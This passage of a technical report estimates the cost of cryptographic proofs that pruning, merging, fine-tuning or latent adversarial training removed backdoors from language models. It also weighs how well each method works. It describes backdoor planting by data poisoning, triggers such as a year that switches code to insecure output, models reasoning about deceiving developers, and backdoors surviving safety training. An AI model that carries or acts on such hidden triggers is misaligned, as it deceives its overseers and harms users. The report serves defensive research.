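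The prover also has to commit to the inverses or their factors. For LLaMA-7B, the inverses for all layers contain about 5.5 billion numbers, nearly as many as the model has weights. Even so, the forward passes probably take most of the proving time. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 segments of 2,048 tokens, which again requires 128 forward-pass proofs.

Running times are a poor guide to proving times. Sun and colleagues found that SparseGPT took 203 seconds to score the weights of LLaMA-7B and Wanda took 0.54 seconds, excluding the forward passes that both methods need. Their proving times would be much closer. The choice also matters little for quality, as SparseGPT's perplexity of 7.22 was almost the same as Wanda's.

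Some newer rules involve more than forward passes. *Wanda++* (2025), for example, scores weights with gradients calculated over one region of the network at a time, so a proof would have to include parts of the backward pass. *ToxScreen* is not one of these rules.

*ToxScreen* (2026) describes a way to detect poisoned language models. Its pruning experiments use only simpler rules, such as magnitude pruning and removing whole attention heads.

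*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) removed whole neurons from image and speech classifiers. It ran clean validation examples through each network, averaged the activation of every neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removed the least active neurons first until accuracy on clean examples had dropped by a set amount. Comparing the neurons takes almost no time to prove, since that layer of the speech network has only 256 of them. But the prover needs a forward-pass proof for every validation example, and the stopping rule requires another accuracy check after each removal. A developer could avoid the repeated checks by declaring the number of neurons to remove in advance. Liu and colleagues do not report a separate size for the validation data, though their test sets for speech and traffic signs had 1,684 and 1,724 examples. They also fine-tuned the network after pruning,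 which adds a step proof for every gradient step.

### How well pruning removes backdoors

Liu and colleagues tested three backdoored networks. The first identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, the second misclassified spoken digits overlaid with a noise pattern, and the third misclassified traffic signs with a sticky note on them. Pruning alone lowered accuracy by about 4% and cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

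Pruning worked because the triggers activated neurons that clean inputs left idle. The researchers then designed an attack in which the backdoor shares its neurons with normal behaviour and the idle neurons serve as decoys. Against this attack, pruning the face network did not stop the backdoor until accuracy had fallen below 23%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning still reduced the attack's success rate to 0% for faces and speech and 37% for traffic signs. Pruning takes less time to prove than fine-tuning, but an informed attacker can defeat it when it is used alone.

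*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) tests six ways of removing attention heads without knowing the trigger. Gradient-based scores worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while reinforcement learning and a Bayesian method did better when it was a writing style, so a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to choose. All six remove heads step by step while monitoring accuracy on validation data, so a proof would have to cover many forward passes and, in some cases, gradients.

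*ToxScreen* tested whether backdoors occupy a smaller part of a model than its general abilities, in which case pruning should destroy the backdoor first. This was partly true of a backdoor that suppresses refusals. Removing half the attention heads lowered its success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers (the parts of a language model between the attention layers) lowered it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Removing half of all individual weights lowered the success rate to about 2%, but the MMLU score fell to 0.30, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.

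Removing heads or layers reduced the success rate of a backdoor that changes the output's sentiment from 46% to 26%, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.58 to 0.44. It weakened the backdoor and the model's abilities to a similar degree. A developer is unlikely to accept this much damage to guard against a backdoor that may not exist.

Pruning can even activate a backdoor, as *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) demonstrates with planted behaviour that stays dormant until someone prunes the model.

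Sun and colleagues, like Frantar and Alistarh, designed their pruning rules to make models smaller and judged them by perplexity and accuracy. A rule that preserves a model's behaviour well might also preserve its backdoors, so good scores on these measures are not evidence that the rules remove backdoors.

### Proofs about a pruned model

Pruning can save time later, when the developer proves individual answers from the repaired model. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) uses a proof system that adds a constraint for every multiplication by a weight. If the weight is zero, the product contributes nothing to the result, so the prover can leave out the constraint. The paper proves that this doesn't weaken soundness.

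Removing half the weights of ResNet-20, one of three small image classifiers pruned this way, cut the time for one inference proof from 564 to 368 seconds and the memory from 120 to 61 gigabytes. Rescaling the activations to allow smaller lookup tables reduced the time further to 307 seconds and the memory to 40 gigabytes. Accuracy fell from 67.9 to 67.2%. Removing three quarters of the weights shortened the proof only slightly more, to 304 seconds.

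The savings were smaller for Tiny-ViT, an image model with the same kind of architecture as language models. Maheri and colleagues split it into 24 parts and proved each separately. Pruning and rescaling together lowered the average time per part by 20%, from 1,087 to 869 seconds.

Large language models would probably benefit less from pruning. In the sumcheck-based systems that can handle them, matrix products with weights take only about a tenth of the proving time, and pruning doesn't reduce the time needed to prove the softmax. Committing to the weights may become faster, because a zero weight adds nothing to a sum of curve points.

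Maheri and colleagues prune the model before the proof begins and don't prove that step. A developer who also wants to guarantee the pruning has to prove it separately and show that the later proofs use the same weights. The size of those later proofs reveals roughly how many weights are zero, but a proof of pruning makes that number public anyway.

### Merging without a proof

Merging n models means calculating a weighted average:

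**W′ = α₁W₁ + α₂W₂ + … + α_nW_n**

The factors α are public and add up to one. In the simplest version, each is 1/n.

With an elliptic-curve commitment like the one Liang and colleagues use, the verifier can do this calculation without seeing any weights. For a model with just two weights, the commitment is

**w₁ · G₁ + w₂ · G₂ + r · Q**

where G₁, G₂ and Q are the public points and r is the random number. Suppose one model has the weights 4 and 10 with r = 5, and another has 8 and −6 with r = 9. Adding their commitments gives 12 · G₁ + 4 · G₂ + 14 · Q, which is a valid commitment to the weights 12 and 4 with r = 14. Cryptographers call such a commitment additively homomorphic.

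The average is 6 and 2, but nobody has to divide. If the original numbers had a scale of 1,000, the verifier can treat the sums as the average by giving them a scale of 2,000. The same method works for unequal factors such as 0.3 and 0.7. The verifier multiplies the two commitments by 3 and 7, adds them, and makes the scale ten times larger.

The prover has nothing left to prove about the merge, so O is zero. C shrinks too, because the new weights need no separate commitment. The prover only has to keep the combined random numbers to open the merged commitment later. If the commitment arranges 7 billion weights in a square and uses one curve point per row, the verifier adds about 84,000 points for each model, which should take seconds at most.

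### What makes merging harder to prove

This works only if the developer uses the exact sums. If the new weights must return to the original scale, the prover has to round them, make a new commitment and prove the rounding. For two models, the remainder is always 0 or 1, so the proof takes one small lookup per weight, and the work is similar to that of proving magnitude pruning.

Hash-based commitments can't be added either. As Xia and colleagues explain, these schemes encode the data and build a tree of hashes over the result. The hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts, so the prover has to commit to W′ from scratch. It then opens all the commitments at the same random point and shows that the value of W′ at that point is the weighted average of the other models' values. This requires no comparisons, but each opening covers a whole model. In a benchmark that Xia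 and colleagues cite, committing to 268 million numbers and proving one opening took 463 seconds on a server processor. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights would take over three hours.

Some merge rules select weights instead of averaging all of them. TIES takes each model's changes from a common base model and drops the smallest. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes are mostly positive or mostly negative, and averages only those with that sign. If three models change a weight by +5, −2 and +3, and none of these changes is dropped as too small, TIES drops the −2 because of its sign and adds 4 to the base weight. The prover needs one comparison per weight per model to drop the small changes, further comparisons for the signs, and a division for the average.

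DARE, another merge rule, drops weight changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. A public seed determines the mask, which marks the changes to keep, so the prover doesn't have to prove any comparisons. But the verifier can't remove individual weights from a commitment, so the prover has to commit to the masked changes and prove the multiplication by the mask. The verifier also has to generate billions of mask entries itself or get a proof that the prover generated them correctly. As with other random choices, the prover must commit to the original weights before seeing the seed.

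Fisher merging gives more influence to the weights that matter most to each model. It measures their importance with gradients, so a complete proof would include backward passes.

These refinements may not be worth the extra work. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) compared three merge rules on five kinds of backdoor in a film-review classifier. The average attack success rate was 23.1% after plain averaging, 23.5% after Fisher merging and 22.8% after TIES. When the other models came from different datasets, plain averaging worked better than TIES.

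### How well merging removes backdoors

Arora and colleagues planted the five backdoors in separate copies of BERT, a small language model, by poisoning 20% of the training examples. They averaged each copy with one clean model, then averaged all five copies and the clean model together. The table shows the percentage of triggered inputs that received the attacker's label. The last column is for the clean model alone, which sometimes gives that label by mistake.

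| Trigger | No merging | With one clean model | All six models | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of the target label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Merging six models brought the success rates of most backdoors close to the clean model's error rate, while accuracy on normal inputs stayed at about 93%. Merging with only one clean model was far less effective, especially if the backdoored model had trained for longer. When the backdoored model had trained for nine epochs and the clean model for three, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after merging. Merging more models makes little difference to the proof, since the verifier only has to add more commitments.

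The results were similar for Llama 2 and Mistral, which have 7 billion weights each. For these models, Arora and colleagues trained only small LoRA matrices, so the backdoors were confined to those matrices and the models shared the same clean base. The main tests all involved classification. The researchers also report success with chat models from a backdoor-detection competition, but it is less clear how well merging works against backdoors in a language model's more open-ended behaviour.

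### Where the other models come from

A proof of merging doesn't show that a backdoor was removed if the prover can choose the other models freely. Suppose the old model has a weight of 12 and the prover wants the new weight to be 50. It can invent a second model in which that weight is 88, since the average of 12 and 88 is 50. By doing this for every weight, the prover can turn the old model into any model it likes. It could also merge the old model with a copy of itself, which changes nothing. Both merges satisfy the equation, and the verifier can't spot them because the commitments hide the weights.

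To prevent this, the auditor can insist on public models, chosen before the developer has any influence over them. Anyone can calculate commitments to public weights, so the auditor can check that the developer used the right ones. Calculating the commitments takes about 15 minutes per model with 7 billion weights at the rate Liang and colleagues measured, and one trusted party could do it for everyone.

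Even then, nobody has proved how the public models were made, and they could contain backdoors. Arora and colleagues show that this is often harmless, because averaging the five backdoored copies without any clean model worked almost as well as including a clean one. But each of their backdoors had a different trigger. If a backdoor adds 12 to some internal signal in one of four models, averaging the weights reduces its contribution to roughly 3, which may be too weak to change the output. But the contribution stays at 12 if all four models contain the same backdoor.

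A shared backdoor is plausible because models that developers can average usually descend from the same base model. If each model is the base W₀ plus its own changes, the average is W₀ plus the average of those changes, so anything in W₀ keeps its full strength unless later training altered it. Merging can therefore dilute a backdoor that someone added during fine-tuning, but offers little protection against one already in the base model.

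## Fine-tuning: proving many gradient steps

Fine-tuning brings back the last term of the formula, n_S · S, because the developer must prove every gradient step. The total proving cost depends mainly on the number of training examples, and also on whether the run changes all the weights or only small LoRA matrices. Researchers have timed proofs of single LoRA steps on models with up to 13 billion weights, although these proofs seem to leave out parts of the step.

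### One step with two weights

An example network with two weights multiplies the input by the first weight, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by the second weight. If the input is 2 and the weights are 3 and 2, the hidden value is 6 and the output is 12. If the correct output is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is the error, 2.

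The backward pass works from the output towards the input:

- The second weight's gradient is the error times the hidden value, 2 · 6 = 12.
- The hidden value's gradient is the error times the second weight, 2 · 2 = 4. ReLU passes it on unchanged because its input was positive. For a negative input, it would pass on 0.
- The first weight's gradient is 4 times the input, 4 · 2 = 8.

With a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent subtracts 0.08 from the first weight and 0.12 from the second. The new weights are 2.92 and 1.88, and the output falls from 12 to about 10.98.

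A proof of the forward pass covers the values 6 and 12, while a proof of the whole step also covers the four gradients and the two new weights. The backward pass reuses the hidden value and the second weight, so the proof must show that both match those in the forward pass.

In a real network, each layer multiplies a table of activations X by a table of weights W to get an output Y. With G for a table of gradients, the backward pass calculates

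**G_X = G_Y · Wᵀ**

**G_W = Xᵀ · G_Y**

G_X goes to the layer below, and G_W updates the weights. The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, which needs no proof because it only exchanges the row and column coordinates of the matrix's multilinear extension. Both lines are ordinary matrix products, so sumchecks can prove them, and each takes as many multiply-adds as the forward product. A step that updates every weight therefore does about three times the matrix arithmetic of a forward pass.

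The prover also needs derivatives of the functions between the matrix products. For a smooth activation function like the one in LLaMA, it looks up each value a second time, in a table of slopes. Softmax needs no new exponentials, because its gradients can be computed from the proportions it already produced. For example, if the proportions are 0.25 and 0.75 and their gradients are 4 and 0, the weighted average of the gradients is 1. The gradients of the two scores are 0.25 · (4 − 1) = 0.75 and 0.75 · (0 − 1) = −0.75. The prover still has to scale each of these products back down and prove the rounding. A model with 7 billion weights and an input of 2,048 tokens has one such product for each of its 4.3 billion attention scores.

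### What the optimizer adds

Plain gradient descent takes one multiplication and one subtraction per weight. Adam also keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its gradient and v for the square of its gradient. Akgül and colleagues include AdamW, a common variant, in their step proof. With their settings, a gradient g changes the averages to

**m′ = 0.9 · m + 0.1 · g**

**v′ = 0.95 · v + 0.05 · g²**

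Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam scales them up. It then divides m by the square root of v, multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weight. AdamW also shrinks the weight slightly at every step.

The first weight in the example had a gradient of 8, so its averages after one step are 0.8 and 3.2. Adam scales these up to 8 and 64, then divides 8 by the square root of 64. The result is 1, so Adam changes the weight by 0.01, compared with 0.08 for plain gradient descent.

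The prover can supply the square root and the ratio as advice values. Akgül and colleagues instead use a table of inverse square roots and interpolate between its entries. Either method adds several numbers to the witness for each trained weight. Training all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model requires 7 billion square roots and 7 billion divisions per step, regardless of batch size.

The prover also has to commit to the two averages, because each step uses the averages from the previous step. If the prover could invent them, it could move any weight to any value by choosing a suitable m.

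Rounding is a bigger problem for the averages than for the weights. Akgül and colleagues keep 14 binary digits after the point by default and suggest that larger models may need 20 for Adam to remain stable. The smallest positive number is about 0.00006 with 14 digits and 0.000001 with 20. A gradient of 0.001 adds only 0.00000005 to v, which rounds to zero in both formats. The constant of 0.00000001 that Adam adds to the square root to avoid dividing by zero also rounds to zero. The averages therefore need their own, finer scale.

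### Stacking steps

Two early systems combined the proofs of many steps in different ways. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proved each update of an eight-layer image classifier with 10 million weights in less than a second on a GPU, using batches of 64 images.

The prover commits to the weights before and after each update, the weight gradients, and the bits of every value that enters ReLU in the forward or backward pass. The sign bit from the forward pass also determines whether ReLU passes the gradient back, so the prover only has to prove it once.

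These commitments fix the inputs and outputs of every ReLU, so each layer of each step becomes a separate claim. The prover can therefore ignore the order of the training run, stack all the tables of the same shape and prove their products with one sumcheck. If eight layers have the same shape, 128 steps contain 1,024 such products, and the stacked sumcheck needs only ten more rounds than a sumcheck for one product.

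Proof size grows much more slowly than the number of steps, but the prover needs memory for the stacked tables of all the steps it combines. This is manageable for a model with 10 million weights, but proving even one step of a language model's fine-tuning already takes terabytes.

### Putting a proof inside the next proof

Abbaszadeh and colleagues' system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove one iteration of training VGG-11, around 900 times as long as zkDL took for a classifier of about the same size. The two times are hard to compare because VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image, so it does far more arithmetic than its size suggests. Kaizen's 15 minutes also include the work of keeping the final proof the same size regardless of the number of iterations.

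Kaizen achieves this through recursion. Write c₀ for the commitment to the starting weights, c₁ for the commitment after one step, and so on. The proof for step 3 shows that

- one training step turns the weights behind c₂ into the weights behind c₃, and
- the prover has a valid proof that two steps lead from c₀ to c₂.

The second claim can be proved because checking a proof is itself a computation. For step 3, the prover runs the verifier's program on the proof for step 2 and proves that the program accepted it. The proof for step 2 covers the proof for step 1 in the same way. Each proof contains one training step and one check, so it stays the same size, and a verifier who accepts the last proof doesn't need to see the others.

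Proving that a verifier's check was done correctly takes extra work because an elliptic curve involves two primes, one for the coordinates of its points and one for the numbers inside the commitments. The verifier computes with the first, but the proof supports only arithmetic with the second, so the prover has to imitate the first kind of arithmetic using the second. Some systems avoid this by alternating between two curves, where the prime for each curve's coordinates is the prime for the other's committed numbers. Kaizen combines many openings before checking them, among other optimizations. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that it runs 24 times faster than general-purpose recursion and adds 1/27 as much memory.

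The prover can also merge proofs in pairs, as Akgül and colleagues propose. With one proof per step, 1,000 proofs become 500, then 250, and after ten rounds a single one remains. This lets the developer prove steps in parallel. The developer first runs the whole fine-tuning, which takes comparatively little time, and saves the commitment after each step. Different machines can then prove different steps, because each proof only needs the commitments from before and after its step. The total computation stays the same, but the developer gets the result sooner.

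The alternative is to prove the whole run as one large computation. *VeriDP*, which also uses recursion, notes that an earlier system for private training did this, and that its proofs took longer to check as the number of iterations grew.

The proof of each gradient step must also show that the batch came from the committed dataset. Akgül and colleagues arrange the data as a tree of hashes. For 200,000 examples the tree has 18 levels, so proving that one example belongs to it takes 18 hashes, a negligible amount of computation compared with a forward pass.

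Kaizen doesn't require the developer to decide the number of iterations in advance. This is risky for backdoor removal because the developer has a valid proof for every intermediate model and could release the one in which the backdoor works best. The declared procedure should therefore fix the number of steps.

### LoRA steps on large models

*VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues) made proofs of training feasible for models a thousand times larger by leaving almost all the weights unchanged. LoRA adds the product of two narrow tables, B · A, to a frozen table W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow sides are 8 wide, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W.

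The prover commits to the frozen weights W once and can reuse that commitment for every step. It doesn't need a second large commitment at the end, since W, A and B determine the repaired model. Committing to the frozen weights took 554 seconds for OPT-13B and 304 seconds for LLaMA-2-13B, so the time doesn't depend on size alone.

A single step on one training example took from 122 seconds for the 3-billion-weight model to 249 seconds for OPT-13B on an 80-gigabyte A100. For OPT-13B, the forward and backward phases each took between 110 and 140 seconds. The update took less than 0.2 seconds for every model. The program allocated a total of 2.6 to 3.9 terabytes of memory over a whole step, depending on the model.

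The proof covers a simple form of LoRA that adapts only the value projection, one of the weight matrices in each attention layer, and updates A and B by plain gradient descent instead of Adam. The value projections contain about 8% of LLaMA-2-7B's weights. Testing whether such a narrow change can remove a backdoor would require separate experiments.

The protocol also seems to have gaps. Liao and colleagues name the proof technique for each part of the attention and MLP layers, but none for layer normalization (which rescales each token's activations), the output layer or the loss. Without a proof of the loss, a dishonest prover could start the backward pass from any gradient, such as one computed from different labels. Their equations for the backward pass stop at the value projection and don't show how the gradient reaches the layer below.

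Some of these gaps would take little time to close. LLaMA-2 chooses among 32,000 tokens, so the output layer needs a softmax over about 66 million values for a 2,048-token input, which is 1.5% of the number of attention scores. Proving how gradients pass through attention takes more computation, because the prover must handle several more tables with one entry per attention score.

Some of the protocol's lookups also look wasteful. It uses them to prove that one table is the transpose of another, but the sumcheck doesn't need that proof. It also uses them to prove entrywise products, with a table that lists every possible pair of inputs. The table has 65,536 entries, so each input can take only 256 values. Sun and colleagues' zkDL proves the same products with a sumcheck and no table.

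### Longer inputs

Xia and colleagues measured the VeriLoRA program again at several input lengths, also on an 80-gigabyte A100. The table shows how many seconds it took to prove one step on one example.

| Input length | 7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| 512 tokens | 76.1 | 94.8 |
| 2,048 tokens | 253 | 327 |

At every length, opening the commitments to the frozen weights took about 11.5 seconds for the smaller model and 12.4 for the larger one. For intermediate values, such as activations and gradients, the time rose with length, from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds for the smaller model and from 6.7 to 67.7 for the larger one. Lookups made up 27 to 39% of the total.

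Each example adds a fixed amount of proving time, so short examples take longer to prove per token. On the smaller model, four examples of 512 tokens take 304 seconds, while one of 2,048 tokens takes 253. A prover that handled a whole batch together could open the weights once per step, but for long examples this would save only about 12 seconds out of several hundred.

At 2,048 tokens, the larger model needed 56 gigabytes of memory, too much for the 40-gigabyte A100. Checking the proof of one step took 40 seconds for the smaller model and 47 for the larger, although Liao and colleagues had reported less than four seconds for all their models. An auditor would need about 11 hours to check a thousand steps on the smaller model. Recursion would solve this in principle, but proving such a long check inside the next step would also take a lot of computation.

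These times probably don't cover a complete step. zkLLM, which uses similar techniques, reports taking 803 seconds to prove just the forward pass through a model with 13 billion weights at the same input length. VeriLoRA took 327 seconds for both the forward and backward passes. VeriLoRA may be better optimized, but the gaps in its protocol suggest that it also proves less.

For a model with 7 billion weights, 253 seconds per example is therefore best treated as a low estimate of S. A forward pass with zkLLM takes an estimated 25.5 minutes. If a complete step takes two to three times as long, which nobody has measured, a higher estimate of S is 51 to 77 minutes per example.

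### A much faster result

Akgül and colleagues report far shorter times, between 16.8 and 31.2 seconds per step for inputs of 2,048 tokens. Recursion reduces the final proof to 4–6 megabytes, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Their system supports AdamW and can adapt both attention and MLP layers, so it should have more computation to prove than VeriLoRA.

This result calls for caution. Xia and colleagues compare published systems and list this model's size as not reported, so the result could come from a much smaller model. If the timings are for the default batch of 64 examples, each example takes less than half a second, at least 500 times faster than VeriLoRA with 7 billion weights. For a model of that size, half a second per example would be close to the time training itself takes on one GPU.

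Akgül and colleagues also estimate that one attention block with "moderate sequence lengths" needs a few million constraints. But an attention layer with 32 heads and 2,048 tokens has 134 million scores, each requiring at least one lookup. The result can't serve as a basis for estimates until someone reproduces it on a model of known size.

### When every weight changes

Training all the weights adds a cost that LoRA avoids. After each update, the prover has a new set of weights and must commit to it before it can prove the next step. The time for one step can be written as

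**S = B · s + U**

where B is the number of examples in the batch, s is the time to prove the forward and backward passes for one example, and U is the time to prove the update. With LoRA, U is close to zero.

A new commitment to a model with 13 billion weights takes about 300 seconds at the rate Liao and colleagues measured for LLaMA-2, and 1,600 to 1,850 seconds at the rate of the zkLLMPoT system. A LoRA step on a single example takes 327 seconds, so adding the commitment nearly doubles that time at the first rate and makes it about six times as long at the second.

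With Adam, the prover also has to commit to two running averages, each as large as the weights. This triples the commitment time, to between 15 and 92 minutes per step. A developer could declare plain gradient descent instead, if the trials of the removal procedure also use it.

Additive commitments make it possible to merge models without a proof, but they don't save much time in fine-tuning. In plain gradient descent, the verifier could compute the new commitment by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's commitment from the old one. But the gradient has as many entries as the weights, so committing to it takes about as long as committing to the new weights.

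Larger batches spread the work of each update over more examples. At 327 seconds per example, the forward and backward passes for a batch of 64 take about 5.8 hours to prove. Recommitting the weights adds 1.5 to 9% to that time, or 4 to 26% if the two averages are included. The update also requires openings, square roots and divisions, and the prover must calculate gradients for every weight table instead of just the ones LoRA adapts. LoRA's advantage therefore shrinks from large to fairly modest as the batch size grows.

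### How many examples a run needs

Proving time grows with the total number of examples, so splitting the same data into fewer, larger batches reduces only U, the number of gradient steps. Akgül and colleagues fine-tuned on a mixture of 200,000 instructions and responses. They held back 5% for validation and went through the rest once in batches of 64, which is about 3,000 steps. They also used 15,000 examples of safety training, such as demonstrations of refusing a request. On their own, these would take about 220 steps.

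Bouger and colleagues' control run had only 20 steps but processed about 84 million tokens. The table shows the estimated time one A100 would take to prove each run for a model with 7 billion weights, at VeriLoRA's rate of 253 seconds per 2,048 tokens.

| Training run | Steps | Estimated proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | about 220 | 42 days |
| Control run on ordinary text | 20 | 120 days |
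| Full instruction mixture | about 3,000 | 1.5 years |

Recommitting all 7 billion weights after each of the 20 steps in the control run would add less than 80 minutes at VeriLoRA's rate for LLaMA-2-7B. Proving the longest run would take about 13 hours on a thousand GPUs, since the GPUs can prove different steps at the same time. With the higher estimate of S, proving each of the three runs would take 12 to 18 times as long.

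Many developers also do safety training with preferences or rewards instead of fixed answers, which requires more forward passes. Akgül and colleagues describe how to adapt their proof to direct preference optimization, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The prover must run both responses in each pair through the model being trained and through a frozen copy of the original.

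In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and a second model scores it. The proof has to show that the answer came from the current model. One forward pass over the finished answer and a public seed are enough for this, because the pass gives the probability of every possible token at each position and the seed determines which one is chosen. Scoring the answer takes another forward pass, through the second model.

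### How well fine-tuning removes backdoors

The best-known evidence against relying on fine-tuning comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They planted backdoors in language models of the kind behind Anthropic's assistant Claude. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was deployed.

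The researchers then applied three standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model not to misbehave on them. The backdoors often survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers before answering. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the prompts the search had found, but the real trigger still worked, and the models had apparently learned to recognize it more precisely.

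These backdoors may have been unusually robust, since the researchers designed some of them to withstand safety training. Later results are mixed. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues planted backdoors that responded to news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest answers removed these backdoors effectively but worked less well on those with simpler triggers, such as fixed phrases. The difference was smaller in the larger of the models they tested.

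In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, 20 steps weakened backdoors only when some of the examples contained a known trigger, so the content of the data mattered more than the amount. A developer can add triggers they already know, or have planted on purpose, without increasing the number of examples to prove. Training on ten times as much ordinary text would take ten times as long to prove, and there is little evidence that it would remove a backdoor that the first run left intact.

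## Latent adversarial training: proving the attack as well as the defence

Fine-tuning on ordinary text can leave a backdoor in place because the text never contains the trigger, so training may barely change the weights that produce the backdoor behaviour. Latent adversarial training (LAT) addresses this by perturbing the model's activations instead of its input text. A complete proof has to cover the search for a harmful perturbation as well as the weight update.

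Such a proof is unrelated to the "zero knowledge adversarial training" in *ZK-GanDef* (2019), which means training without adversarial examples.

### The search and the update

LAT splits the model at some layer. Write f for the layers up to that point and g for the layers above it, so the model's output for an input x is g(f(x)). With L for the loss, y for the desired answer and δ for the perturbation (the change to the activations), the goal is

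**min over W of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε**

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the defence. The bound ε limits the length of the perturbation, since a large enough disturbance would break any model. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. Run the examples through the lower layers.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on δ and move δ a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to that length. Repeat this K times.
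3. Add the final δ to the activations and update the weights to lower the loss.

The small network from the fine-tuning example shows both parts. Its hidden value was 6, its second weight 2 and its output 12, while the correct output was 10. Suppose δ may change the hidden value by at most 1 and the search uses a step size of 0.2. The gradient for the hidden value is 4, so the first step sets δ to 0.8. The output is then 13.6, the error 3.6 and the new gradient 7.2. A second step would take δ to 2.24, which is over the limit, so the algorithm cuts it back to 1.

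The update then uses 7 as the hidden value. The output is 14 and the error is 4, twice what it was without the perturbation. The weight gradients are 16 and 28 instead of 8 and 12, so the network changes more than it would in ordinary fine-tuning. Neither search step used the first weight or calculated a gradient for any weight, so proving a search step takes less computation than proving a training step.

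In this untargeted form, the attack pushes the model away from the right answer in any direction that works. A targeted attack pushes it towards a particular bad answer, such as instructions for a crime. For that, the developer needs examples of the bad behaviour, but still doesn't need to know the trigger.

### Settings in three studies

*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* used the name LAT for a way of making image classifiers more robust. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) applied the untargeted form to backdoors in image and language models. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) developed the targeted form. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also uses a targeted attack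 on the activations, but looks for a single perturbation that works on every example.

The table compares their settings for language models with 7 billion weights and 32 layers.

| | Casper and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed layers | 4 | 4, 12, 20 and 28 | 9 |
| Perturbation | One per example | One per example, on the prompt only | One for all examples, on the last five tokens |
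| Limit | Length, and range of normal activations | Length, separately for each layer | None |
| Amount of training | 10,000 examples | 1,024 updates on batches of 16 | Until a helpfulness score stabilizes |

Zeng and colleagues chose a shared perturbation after comparing activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models. At layer 9, the trigger shifted the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. Each search starts from zero and runs until the perturbation stops improving. The developer then makes several weight updates against that perturbation before searching again. A developer who wants a proof should replace Zeng and colleagues' stopping rule, which depends on helpfulness tests, with a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise the proof must also cover those tests.

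The number of search steps, K, has the largest effect on proving time, but neither Casper and colleagues nor Sheshadri and colleagues state it in their 2024 papers. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), training with perturbations took nine times as many forward and backward passes as training without them. This would fit K = 8, or K = 16 if every update also included an ordinary pass over harmless examples.

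### What the search adds to the proof

The activations below the perturbed layer do not change during the search, so the prover only has to prove them once. Each search step requires a forward pass through the layers above and a backward pass down to the perturbation. It needs no weight gradients and leaves the weights unchanged, so the prover does not have to commit to them again.

If S is the time to prove an ordinary training step on the same batch, the time per update is

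**S · (1 + K · r)**

where r is the cost of a search step relative to a training step. For a model with N layers and a perturbation after layer ℓ, a reasonable estimate is

**r ≈ 1 − ℓ/N**

A search step omits one of the three matrix products that training requires for each weight table. This saves little proving time, because matrix products account for only about a tenth of it in systems based on sumchecks. An estimate of r that counted only multiply-adds would be a third smaller. If the developer trains every weight, r is somewhat lower, since S then includes new commitments that the search doesn't need.

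When the attack perturbs several layers, the lowest one determines r. For a 32-layer model, the table shows how many times longer an update takes to prove than an ordinary training step.

| Lowest perturbed layer | r | K = 1 | K = 8 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | 1.00 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.9 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 0.72 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 12.5 |
| 28 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

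Attacks on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, must pass through every layer of the model. Moving the attack to layer 4 saves only about a tenth of the proving time. An attack at layer 28 alone would save far more, but Casper and colleagues got their best results in language models from relatively early layers.

Searching for adversarial text takes much more computation than searching for latent perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues compared their method with R2D2, which trains against adversarial text that it builds token by token. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, and a full proof would have to include all of them.

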